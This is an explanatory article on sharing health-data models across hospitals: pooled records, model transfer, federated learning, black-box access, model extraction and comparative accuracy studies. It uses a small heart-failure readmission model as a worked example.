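# Sharing a trained model, federated learning or pooled records: privacy and data-use rules for health data

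## How hospitals can learn from each other's patient records

Hospitals build statistical models from the records of past patients to estimate what will happen to new patients. These models tend to improve with data from more patients and a wider variety of them, but most hospitals see too few patients with any one disease. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, saw only about 10% of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). For a rare disease, every hospital may have too few patients to build an accurate model on its own.

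Three arrangements let an institution learn from patients it has never treated. With *pooled data*, several institutions copy their patient records to one place and train a model there. With *model transfer*, one institution trains a model on its own records and lets another have or use the model, but not the records. With *federated learning*, several institutions train one model together by exchanging model updates in repeated rounds, while the records stay where they are. Rules on health data discourage pooling and favour the other two. But models and updates are both computed from patient records, and either can carry traces of those patients. A model small enough to write out in full helps show what those traces might be.

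### A model with four weights

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, and many patients return to hospital soon after going home. The *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* of CMS, the US Medicare agency, defines a readmission as an unplanned return to the same or another acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge, whatever the main diagnosis on return. The national readmission rate for heart failure was 19.7% between July 2021 and June 2024, according to CMS data in Becker's Hospital Review's *22 hospitals with the lowest heart failure readmission rates*.

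Suppose a hospital wants to estimate this risk for each patient on the day of discharge. Logistic regression is one of the simplest methods. It multiplies a few facts about the patient by fixed numbers, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁ × (decades of age above 70) + w₂ × (raised creatinine) + w₃ × (hospital stay in the past six months)

probability of readmission = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

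Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a raised level suggests poor kidney function. The last two inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The four numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the *weights*, also called parameters, and the formula with its weights filled in is the *model*. With the invented weights −2.0, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.50, an 80-year-old with a recent hospital stay and normal creatinine gets z = −1.4, a risk of 20%. With raised creatinine, the same patient gets z = −0.6, a risk of 35%.

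Medical papers usually report such weights as odds ratios. A weight of 0.80 multiplies the odds of readmission by e^0.80, or about 2.2. In a cohort of 300 heart-failure patients, *Predictors of 30-Day Readmission in Patients With Heart Failure* gives an odds ratio of 1.89 for raised creatinine, or a weight of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval is 1.11 to 3.11, so the weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.13, and 300 patients are too few to estimate it precisely.

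*Training* is the search for weights that give a low *loss*, which is a measure of error. For one patient, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the patient with a 35% risk returns to hospital, the loss is 1.04. If not, it is 0.44. The loss on a set of records is the average over its patients.

The *gradient* gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would reduce this loss. (Strictly, the mathematical gradient points towards higher loss, and training subtracts it.) In logistic regression each patient's contribution is simple:

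gradient for a weight = (predicted probability − outcome) × input

The outcome is 1 for a patient who returned and 0 for one who did not. For the patient with a predicted risk of 35%, who did return, the gradient's entry for creatinine is (0.35 − 1) × 1 = −0.65. A *training step* subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple, or learning rate, of 0.1, this patient alone would change the creatinine weight from 0.80 to 0.865. A patient with normal creatinine would not change that weight, because the input is 0. In practice, the computer averages the gradient over many patients before each step and repeats the steps until the loss stops falling.

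In an invented example, hospital A has records of 10,000 heart-failure patients and hospital B has 1,000. Each fits the four-weight model to its own records, and the creatinine weight is 0.80 at A and 0.25 at B. If a fifth of the patients return within 30 days and 29% have raised creatinine, the margin of error is roughly ±0.11 at A and ±0.34 at B. Hospital B therefore cannot tell from its own patients whether raised creatinine matters, which is a good reason to want A's help. However, the gap between the two weights is too wide to put down to chance. The hospitals probably differ in their patients, care or record-keeping, so A's weight may not be quite right for B.

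### Pooled data

To pool records, hospital B copies its 1,000 records to hospital A, or both hospitals copy theirs to a third party. Each record is a row with the patient's age, creatinine, earlier stays and outcome, though real extracts usually hold much more. The model then trains on all 11,000 rows as if they came from one hospital. Records leave a hospital once, with another delivery whenever the partners want newer data. Whoever runs the central store can see every row.

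Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, rank pooling records as the arrangement with the highest exposure, because it depends entirely on trust in the central custodian. A trusted research environment is a controlled computing facility where approved researchers send in their code and staff check the results before release. This limits who holds the records, because researchers cannot take them away, but in a centralised facility the records have still left the hospital.

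Pooling lets someone look at all the data together. If hospital B's laboratory reports creatinine in different units from hospital A's, an analyst with both sets of rows will probably notice. Nobody can make that direct comparison in federated learning, and *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) notes this drawback. The briefing is from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

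Hospitals have several reasons not to pool their records. Privacy law restricts the copying of identifiable health records, and the contracts under which a hospital obtained data may forbid passing them on. Doctors also owe their patients professional secrecy, and *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the health-data project CVDLINK, notes that patients who doubt this secrecy may be less willing to share their data. Hospitals and companies also compete, and may not want to give a rival a large set of records, which is a valuable asset. Ellrott and colleagues add that pooling requires negotiating a long series of agreements, puts the computing and storage costs on one site, and creates a single store that would expose everyone's records at once if it were breached.

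### Model transfer

Here A trains on its own 10,000 patients and sends B the result. For the readmission model that means four numbers and a note on how to prepare the inputs, such as the creatinine level that counts as raised. Nothing else needs to cross the boundary, and it crosses once, or again when A issues a new version. B's staff can read the weights, as can anyone to whom B passes the file. A learns nothing about B's patients. (A could also keep the file and only answer queries, but then the details of B's patients would travel to A with each query.)

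Medical researchers have long shared trained models without calling it model transfer. A journal article that prints a full table of coefficients gives the model to every reader. For example, *Prediction tool for discharge disposition and 30-day readmission using electronic health records* reports a seven-predictor readmission model for patients with traumatic brain injury, including the intercept (−3.310), the age coefficient (0.011) and the remaining coefficients.

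Newer models are far too large to print. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model with 2.2 million weights that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. Its developers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, then applied it without changing the weights to the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of who falls ill, it averaged 0.67 on the Danish data, slightly below its 0.69 on British data.

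Most of the work was putting the Danish records into the same form as the British ones. The team converted pre-1995 diagnoses from an older coding system, dropped codes that the British data lacked, and treated smoking, alcohol and body weight as missing because the Danish registries did not hold them. Hospital B would have to do the same on a smaller scale. The two models also differ in their privacy risk. The four numbers in the simpler model can hold very little information about 10,000 individuals, whereas Delphi-2M has more than five weights for each person in its training data. That is a reason to check whether Delphi-2M retains information about those people, though not evidence that it does.

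The recipient can train the model further on its own records. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), researchers took a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and continued its training on other hospitals' data. If B did this with A's model, the new weights would depend on both hospitals' patients, so before sharing them B would itself have to consider whether they could disclose patient information.

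### Federated learning

Model transfer lets B benefit from A's patients but gives A nothing in return, whereas federated learning lets each hospital benefit from the other's patients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term in work at Google that aimed to train models on data held on people's phones. Hospitals have since adopted the method with far fewer participants, each holding far more data. In September 2026, the DataTools4Heart project was testing its system on real clinical records at seven hospitals, from Sweden to Romania, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

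The standard algorithm is *federated averaging*. Say that site k holds nₖ patients and that all the sites together hold n. A coordinating server, also called the aggregator, sets the starting weights, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current weights w to every site.
2. Each site starts from w and takes one or more training steps on its own records, which gives it changed weights wₖ.
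3. Each site sends wₖ back to the server. This message is its *update*. (In some versions the site sends a gradient instead.)
4. The server computes the new shared weights as an average in which each site counts in proportion to its patients:

new w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

The rounds continue until the model is good enough or stops improving. For the two hospitals, A counts for 10,000/11,000 and B for 1,000/11,000. If in some round A returns a creatinine weight of 0.80 and B returns 0.25, the new shared weight is

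(10,000 × 0.80 + 1,000 × 0.25) / 11,000 = 0.75

The server does the same for the other three weights. This only makes sense if both hospitals use the same inputs with the same definitions, because each weight depends on the model's other inputs. In *Clinical factors associated with 30-day heart failure readmission*, age was associated with readmission on its own, but was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added other measurements. Age weights from models with and without those measurements are different quantities, so their average would mean very little.

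To explain why averaging weights works, McMahan and colleagues start from the case in which each site takes exactly one step per round, using all its records. Site k starts with the shared weights w and returns w − η × gₖ, where η is the learning rate and gₖ is the site's average gradient. The average of these results, weighted by each site's share of the patients (nₖ / n), is w − η × Σ (nₖ / n) × gₖ. The sum is the average gradient over all n patients, so the server takes the same step as pooled training would, without any record moving.

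Sending a message after every step is slow, so federated averaging usually lets each site take many steps before it sends an update. In one of the Google experiments, a model for recognising handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one step per round, but only 18 when each participant went through its own data 20 times before sending an update. When most participants held examples of only two digits, the same change cut the rounds from 483 to 173, a much smaller gain. Hospitals with different kinds of patients are closer to this second case. Federated averaging remains the baseline method in medicine, and it still does worse when sites differ, according to *Safeguarding biomedical AI*.

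Hospitals can also do too much local training in each round. If A and B both trained to the end every time, the shared weight they started from would no longer affect the result. A would always return 0.80, B would always return 0.25, and the shared weight would stay at 0.75 however many rounds they ran. That may be close to the result of pooled training, but it is generally not the same, because the best fit to all 11,000 patients is not the average of two separate best fits. Training this way amounts to a meta-analysis, the long-established practice of combining the finished results of separate studies. Malpetti and colleagues report that in several studies of genetic sequencing data, federated learning came closer than meta-analysis to the results of a centralised analysis.

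In every round, each site receives a full set of model weights from the server and sends a full set back. Each set is usually only a few megabytes, though it can reach 150 for big image models, according to Malpetti and colleagues. The server can read each site's update unless the partners add further protection, so it matters who runs the server. An independent body may run it, but *Federated learning frameworks* notes that one of the participating sites can also host it, in which case one hospital might be reading another's updates directly. A cloud company may supply the machines. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Jacquemin, 2026) lists the parties to a typical medical project as hospitals, an aggregator, a research consortium and an infrastructure provider.

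With only two hospitals, a neutral server does not hide much anyway. A knows that it sent 0.80 and that 0.75 came back. If it also knows how many patients each side has, it can work out what B sent:

(11,000 × 0.75 − 10,000 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 0.25

With three or more hospitals A could recover only the combined contribution of the others, unless some of them compared notes.

Federated learning also produces a shared model, which every participant normally keeps and which can reveal the same things about its training patients as a transferred model can. The updates may leak information too. Over 100 rounds, hospital B would send out 100 sets of weights, all computed from the same 1,000 patients. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the records behind it and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that if a model's inputs are individual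 words, the non-zero entries of a gradient can show exactly which words a person typed. The EDPS accordingly warns against assuming that either the updates or the resulting model are anonymous.

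## What a black-box model is and what the recipient can do with it

When hospital A transfers its readmission model to hospital B, what B can do with it depends mainly on whether B can read the weights. The term "black box" does not make this clear, because it can mean that a model is hard to interpret, that users can only query it, or that it arrived as a sealed file.

### Three meanings of "black box"

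In everyday use, a black-box model is one whose workings nobody can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the term to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and also to proprietary ones. Having the weights does not make a complicated model understandable. For example, someone could have all 2.2 million weights of Delphi-2M and still be unable to explain why the model ranks one patient above another.

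Security researchers use "black-box" to describe how users can access a model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call a model black-box if users can reach it only through a prediction interface, and white-box if they can download it and run it themselves. Plainer terms for these are *query-only access* and *weight access*. The four-weight readmission model is easy to understand, but it would be a black box in this sense if A kept it on its own server and only answered queries.

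Suppliers also hand over models as sealed files. A might send B a compiled program with a form where staff enter a patient's details and read off a risk. This looks the same as a query service to B's staff, but the program has to load the weights into the memory of a computer that B controls. B's technicians can take the program apart or copy the memory while it runs. Encrypting the file does not prevent this, because the program needs the key to run. A licence can forbid B to extract the weights but cannot technically prevent it.

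A recipient who holds the file therefore has access to the weights, whatever interface came with it. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes the same distinction in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*. It says that a provider that hands over a whole model must consider white-box attacks and will find it harder to monitor how others use the model.

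*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what each kind of access lets an outside auditor do, and most of the list also applies to a hospital. With query-only access, B can test the model on its own patients and try unusual inputs. With weight access, B can also compute gradients, examine the model's internal workings, copy it and continue its training. The paper adds that testing by query can miss failures that the usual test cases do not trigger.

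### Query services and weights files

With a query service, B learns less about A's patients than it would from a weights file, but A receives the details of every patient that B asks about. The ICO notes that a model usually needs all its inputs for each person. These inputs are still personal data after they are turned into numbers. If B queries the model for all 1,000 of its own patients, A receives everything in the table that B did not want to pool except the outcomes.

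If A gives B a weights file, B's records can stay on B's own systems, and the ICO suggests running models locally for this reason. However, A can no longer see how B uses the model or limit the number of queries, so A's patients are less protected. A query service lets A keep that control, but it exposes B's patients more because their records have to leave B's systems.

### Combining models from several hospitals

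Hospitals can also combine models they have each trained on their own patients' data. In *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017) simulated several ways of doing this with medical images divided among four imaginary institutions.

In an *ensemble*, each hospital trains a separate model and the user averages the predictions. If A's model gives a patient a 35% risk and B's gives 25%, the ensemble gives 30%. An ensemble can involve either kind of access, since the hospitals can exchange the model files or run the models as query services.

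In *single weight transfer*, one hospital trains the model until it stops improving on a separate set of validation patients, then sends the weights to the next hospital, which continues the training. Each hospital has one turn. In *cyclical weight transfer*, each hospital trains the model for a fixed number of passes through its data, between 1 and 20 in the simulation, and the model cycles through the hospitals repeatedly. Cyclical transfer came closest to the accuracy of training on pooled data.

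Cyclical transfer is very close to federated learning, and *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* classes both kinds of weight transfer as federated methods. The hospitals train one after another and need no server, unlike in federated averaging. But each hospital receives the previous hospital's full set of weights before they have been averaged with other hospitals' results. With only two hospitals, B can subtract the weights it sent from the weights it gets back and see exactly how A's training changed them.

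Some kinds of model contain individually identifiable patient information. Chang and colleagues assumed that models contain none, which was part of their reason for presenting model sharing as an alternative to sharing patient data.

### Sharing only predicted labels

Hospitals can learn from each other without exchanging weights at all. Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2023), in *Little is Enough*, propose a method called federated co-training, or FedCT. It needs a set of records that every hospital can see and that nobody has labelled, such as a public collection of X-rays. Training then works as follows:

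1. Each hospital trains a model on its own patients.
2. Each hospital uses its model to label the common records, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and sends only these labels to a server.
3. The server takes a majority vote on each record and sends the results back.
4. Each hospital adds the common records, with the winning labels, to its own training data and trains again.

The hospitals repeat these steps, and each keeps its own model. Because no one averages weights, one hospital can use a decision tree and another a neural network. The messages are also small. In one test with 10,000 common images, each participant sent about 12.2 kilobytes per round, compared with 2.6 megabytes for federated averaging, and accuracy was nearly the same.

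The labels in FedCT are *hard* labels, which give a category and no probability. Earlier methods shared *soft* labels, the probabilities themselves, which carry more information about the training data. Hard labels suit diagnosis better than risk prediction. Under A's readmission model, even an 80-year-old with raised creatinine and a recent hospital stay has a risk of only 35%. If "readmitted" means a risk above 50%, almost every patient is labelled "not readmitted", and the hospitals learn almost nothing from each other. They would have to agree on a lower cut-off, such as 20%, and even then they would share only whether each patient's risk is above or below it.

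FedCT also works best with at least three hospitals, because a vote between two can tie and the proof that the labels eventually stop changing assumes three or more. The Lamarr Institute's *Little Is Enough*, an article by one of the method's developers, lists as an open question how closely the common records must resemble the hospitals' own patients.

### Training with forward passes only

Another approach, *split learning*, divides the model itself. Each hospital holds the first few layers of a neural network, and a server holds the rest. The hospital runs a patient's record through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, an encoded version of the record, to the server. In the standard version, the server also receives the true outcome. It finishes the calculation, compares the prediction with that outcome and sends back a gradient, which the hospital uses to adjust its own layers.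 *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on hospital records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model predicted whether a patient would go home or to another care facility the next day, and its first layer turned 2,808 inputs per patient into 64 numbers.

BlackFed removes the gradient that the server sends back. Paranjape, Sikder and colleagues presented it in *Federated Black-Box Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The task is segmentation, or marking the exact outline of something in an image, such as a polyp in the bowel. Each hospital holds a small two-layer network, and the server holds a large one.

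Without a gradient, a hospital has to find out by trial which changes to its weights would help. It moves all its weights slightly in a random direction, runs its images forward through both parts of the model and records the loss. It then repeats this with the opposite move. If Θ stands for the hospital's weights, Δ for the random direction and c for a small number, the slope of the loss in that direction is approximately

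(loss at Θ + cΔ − loss at Θ − cΔ) / 2c

The hospital moves its weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. After several rounds, the hospital's weights stay fixed while the server trains its own part with ordinary gradients. Then the next hospital takes its turn. Because training on one hospital's images can undo what the server learned from another's, the second version of BlackFed saves a separate copy of the server's weights for each hospital.

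Paranjape and colleagues call BlackFed a black-box method because no weights or gradients pass between the hospital and the server. But the server does receive an encoded version of every training image, and both it and the hospital have the correct outlines. Paranjape and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could use the outlines to recreate the images. BlackFed's accuracy was close to that of a model trained on pooled data for skin lesions but well below it for bowel polyps. The hospital never holds a complete model, so it has to send the server an encoded image for every future patient.

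The table compares what the parties see in each arrangement, before any extra protection.

| Arrangement | What a participating hospital sees | What the model's owner or the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Query service | Predictions | The inputs for every patient in a query |
| Weights file | All the weights | Nothing about the recipient's patients |
| Ensemble | Other hospitals' weights or only their predictions | The inputs for every query, if the models run as services |
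| Single or cyclical weight transfer | The full weights from the previous hospital | No server needed |
| Federated averaging | The shared weights in every round | Every hospital's update |
| Label sharing (FedCT) | The winning labels on the common records | Each hospital's labels on the common records |
| Split learning | Its own layers and the gradients sent back | Its own layers, encoded records and usually the outcomes |
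| BlackFed | Its own layers and the effect of its changes on the loss | Its own layers, encoded images and the correct outlines |

### Models that contain patient records

Model transfer means sending a model without the records, but some models cannot work without them. A *nearest-neighbour* model predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data and using their outcomes. It learns no weights, and the model file is essentially a table of past patients. If A sent B a nearest-neighbour model for readmission, B could read the age, creatinine level and outcome of each of A's 10,000 patients.

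A *support vector machine* separates two groups of patients, such as those who returned and those who did not, by drawing a boundary between them. It keeps the training records that fix the position of the boundary. If the boundary is a straight line or a flat plane, A can reduce these records to one weight per input and delete them before sending the model. If the boundary is curved, the model generally has to include the records themselves.

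The ICO treats handing over either kind of model as a transfer of personal data if the training records are personal data. The file contains those records by design, so the recipient can get them without an attack. Query-only access hides the records but does not make them safe, since Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed training images from a related kind of model through queries alone. A therefore needs to check what kind of model it is sending before calling an arrangement model transfer.

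### A model sealed in a hardware enclave

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its code and data encrypted in memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read them. If A put its model in an enclave on B's computer, B could send in patient details and get back predictions without seeing the weights. A would not see the patient details either, provided the enclave sent nothing back to A.

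This is the exception to the rule that holding the file gives weight access. B has the file only in a form it cannot read, so it has query-only access. The type of access depends on whether the recipient can read the weights, and the file's location is only a guide to that. An enclave can fail, however. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes side-channel attacks, which exploit unintended signals from the hardware or software running a model, such as the time a calculation takes.

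An enclave could let B do more than query the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets users run any process on a model, including further training, without being able to copy its weights. Preventing copying depends on checking what leaves the enclave. If B could ask how much each input affects z, the sum behind the readmission model's predictions, the answers would be the model's weights. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use model explanations, states that one such query is enough to reveal the weights of a linear model.

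### Copying a model by querying it

An attacker can build a copy of a model by querying it repeatedly and using its ordinary predictions, which is called *model extraction*. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes this from theft of the model file, because the attacker needs no access to the weights or the training data.

The readmission model has four unknown numbers, so B needs only four queries. B can invent the patients, and can recover z from each answer because z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Suppose A's service rounds its answers to whole percentages:

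| Invented patient | Predicted risk | z |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, normal creatinine, no recent stay | 12% | −1.992 |
| Aged 80, otherwise the same | 13% | −1.901 |
| Aged 70, raised creatinine | 23% | −1.208 |
| Aged 70, recent stay | 18% | −1.516 |

The first row gives b directly. Subtracting b from the other rows gives weights of 0.09, 0.78 and 0.48, close to the true values of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.50. Without the rounding, B would get the true values exactly.

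Tramèr and colleagues showed that this works for any logistic regression, with one query more than the number of inputs. The number of patients in the training data makes no difference. They also copied models they had set up on commercial services, including one on Amazon's that took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Their copy of a small neural network with 2,225 weights agreed with the original on over 99.9% of test cases after 11,125 queries. When a service returned only labels and no probabilities, extraction needed up to 100 times as many queries.

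A model is harder to copy when the attacker lacks the kind of data it was built for. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes attempts to copy a model that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine types. The attackers queried it with quite different images, and their copies reached only 37% to 40% accuracy, though random guessing would give about 11%.

Hospital B does not have that problem, because it has real heart-failure patients. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied models of tabular data, the kind found in most patient records, using only the models' predictions. Their attack assumes that the attacker has some records similar to the training data, sees probabilities and knows what type of model it is copying. A partner hospital would often meet all these conditions. For models with continuous inputs such as age, the copies agreed with the originals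 7.0 percentage points more often than copies from an earlier attack that also used the service's explanations. Hospital A therefore gains little by withholding such explanations if it still returns probabilities.

The ICO suggests monitoring queries and limiting their number, which can slow the copying of a large model. But a recipient can work out the weights of a model this small with four queries, and no useful limit would prevent that. A copy of a large model may only imitate its predictions, without reproducing its weights or all the information they contain about the training patients.

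### Adapting the model to hospital B

A's model may not suit B's patients, and B cannot train it further with query-only access. But B can still change how it uses the predictions.

The simplest method is *recalibration*, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match the local rate of readmission. Suppose that 20% of heart-failure patients return within 30 days at A, but only 10% at B. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning:

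overall odds at A = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.250

overall odds at B = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

correction factor = 0.111 / 0.250 = 0.444

If A's model predicts a risk of 30% for one of B's patients, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. Multiplying by 0.444 gives 0.190, and converting back to a probability gives 0.190 / 1.190, or about 16%.

The correction is valid only if A's model is accurate at A and the two hospitals differ only in how many patients return. The patients who return must have the same mix of ages, creatinine levels and earlier stays at both hospitals, and so must the patients who do not. This assumption can easily fail. If fewer patients return to B because B's patients are younger and have healthier kidneys, A's model already takes that into account. A predicted 30% may then be right, and the correction would wrongly cut it almost in half.

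B can avoid relying on this assumption by using its own patients' outcomes. It collects A's predictions for patients whose outcomes it knows, then fits two numbers, a and c, in

new z = a + c × (z from A's prediction)

Here a raises or lowers every risk, and c spreads the risks out or pulls them together. These two numbers are much easier to estimate from 1,000 patients than the weights of a large model. As long as c is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order of risk. It can therefore fix risks that are too high for every patient, but it cannot fix a model that gives too much weight to creatinine, as A's appears to do for B's patients.

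*Stacking* can. B trains a second model that takes A's prediction as one of its inputs. *Local and Distributed Machine Learning for Inter-hospital Data Utilization* trained separate models at two centres to predict outcomes after TAVI, a procedure that replaces a heart valve through a thin tube, then combined their predictions with a logistic regression. B could do the same with A's model and its own, or add raised creatinine as an extra input. If the second model gave that input a weight of −0.55 and left z from A's prediction unchanged, the total weight on creatinine would fall from 0.80 to 0.25, the value B found in its own records. But B would still estimate that correction from 1,000 patients, so it would be about as uncertain as B's original weight.

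If B does not know what happened to its patients, it cannot use recalibration on local outcomes or stacking, but it can use *black-box domain adaptation*. B runs its own records through A's model, treats the predictions as provisional labels and trains a new model on them, often giving less weight to low-confidence predictions. The new model belongs to B, which can run it without sending A any more records. However, the new model is trained on the errors in A's predictions. If A's model overstates the effect of creatinine, so will the labels, and B has no outcomes with which to detect the error. Training a new model on A's predictions is technically a form of model extraction, so B would need A's permission.

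## Accuracy under model transfer, federated learning and pooled data

Researchers usually compare model transfer and federated learning with a model trained on the pooled records, because that model has the most information to learn from. The most common measure is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, a model that predicts half of every patient's true risk has the same AUC as one that predicts the true risks.

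Few studies make a complete comparison, which would test four models on the same patients: one transferred from another hospital, one trained by the patients' own hospital, one trained by federated learning and one trained on pooled records. Such a comparison would also include a hospital that took no part in the training.

### Early studies

In the simulation by Chang and colleagues, cyclical weight transfer roughly matched training on pooled data, and did better when the model moved between institutions more often. But the simulation divided one collection of images among imaginary institutions, so it left out many of the differences in equipment and patients between real hospitals.

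*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) reported a much larger test with real hospitals. The model, EXAM, used a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient would need. Twenty institutions trained it on 16,148 cases. On each institution's own test patients, the locally trained models had an average AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.920 for the federated model. The local models' average fell to 0.667 on test patients from all the institutions. This second test is close to model transfer, because most of the patients came from outside the hospital that trained the model.

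EXAM also did well at three outside hospitals, with an average AUC of 0.944 for predictions 24 hours ahead. But all three were in Massachusetts, and five of the training sites were in the Boston area, so this was a fairly easy test. The main results did not include a baseline model trained on pooled data, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost by using federated learning.

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on scans from 6,314 patients. The federated model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. The team then released the finished model, so hospitals outside the federation could get it by model transfer.

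### Comparisons on hospital records

Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, tested all four kinds of model. They used records from only two hospitals, covering 79,850 operations in Gainesville, Florida, and 28,636 in Jacksonville, to predict nine complications, including sepsis and a long stay in intensive care. They also tested each hospital's model at the other hospital, which is plain model transfer.

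*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 122,251 intensive-care stays at three US health systems (the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess). The model has 76.9 million weights and treats a hospital stay as a sequence of events, such as laboratory results or transfers between departments. It learns to predict the next event, then turns a patient's first 24 hours into a list of numbers. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict each of 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The researchers had all the records in one place, so they could compare federated and pooled training directly.

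The table gives average AUCs from both studies. The Florida figures are averages over the nine complications, for models that used only information from before surgery. The event-model figures are for versions trained for one pass through the data.

| Test | Transferred model | Hospital's own model | Federated model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, patients in Gainesville | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
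| Ren and colleagues, patients in Jacksonville | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Burkhart and colleagues, event model | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| Burkhart and colleagues, LightGBM | 0.715 | 0.793 | Not tested | 0.795 |

Transferred models did worst in every row. Accuracy fell slightly when the larger Florida hospital's model moved to the smaller one, and much more in the other direction. Federated learning came close to pooling on AUC, but the gap was wider on another measure for long intensive-care stays in Jacksonville. Ren and colleagues calculated the share of patients flagged by each model who really had the outcome, averaged over different cut-offs. It was 0.71 for the federated model and 0.77 for the pooled model.

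LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, lost 0.079 when it moved to another health system, while the event model lost 0.019. This comparison probably overstates the event model's advantage, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have fitted the final logistic regressions on the receiving system's own patients. If so, some of the advantage came from that local fitting, which required the receiving system to supply known outcomes, as stacking would.

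Pooling itself raised the event model's AUC by only 0.013 over local training, and by 0.006 when the researchers trained the model for longer. The federated event model was slightly less accurate than the local ones. Each of these health systems had at least 15,000 stays to train on, but most hospitals that want help have far fewer.

Eleven hospital networks in the Austrian state of Styria differ much more in size. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026) used data from 29,479 patients in these networks to predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion that is common in hospital. Each network trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, and the researchers averaged the forests' predictions. Because there were no repeated rounds of training, this is an ensemble of transferred models, although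 the researchers call it federated learning.

On test patients from all eleven networks, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.855. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.843 when the forests were weighted by their networks' number of delirium cases, but only 0.794 when they were weighted equally. Forests trained on a single network had AUCs from 0.633 to 0.829, which is roughly how each would perform as a transferred model. The test data included no hospital outside these networks.

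These scores partly reflect how well a model tells the networks apart, because 63% of the patients in one network had delirium and only 11% in another. Testing each network's patients separately avoids this problem. In those tests, the weighted ensemble raised the AUC from 0.718 to 0.780 for a network with 740 patients, but lowered it from 0.699 to 0.669 for one with 552. Both estimates are imprecise because the networks are small. The network with the most patients, which specialised in geriatrics, had an AUC of 0.911 with its own forest and 0.908 with the pooled one, so adding the other networks' data did not improve its result.

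### How much a hospital gains from others' data

The benefit of federated learning depends on how many patients a hospital has and how large the model is. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients in total. Federated learning raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. Most of the substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

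Burkhart and colleagues tested how much data a hospital needs before its own model performs as well as one trained elsewhere. They trained a federated model at two of the health systems and compared it with local models trained on growing numbers of stays at the third. The federated model performed better at first, but the local models generally caught up at about 3,000 stays. EXAM's large gains fit this pattern, since its 20 institutions averaged about 800 cases each.

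Hospital B has 1,000 patients and would probably benefit from joining other hospitals to train a large model. Joining them to train the four-weight readmission model might leave its AUC almost unchanged. B's own estimate of the creatinine weight is very uncertain, but a model can rank patients fairly well with imprecise weights.

### Reviews of the evidence

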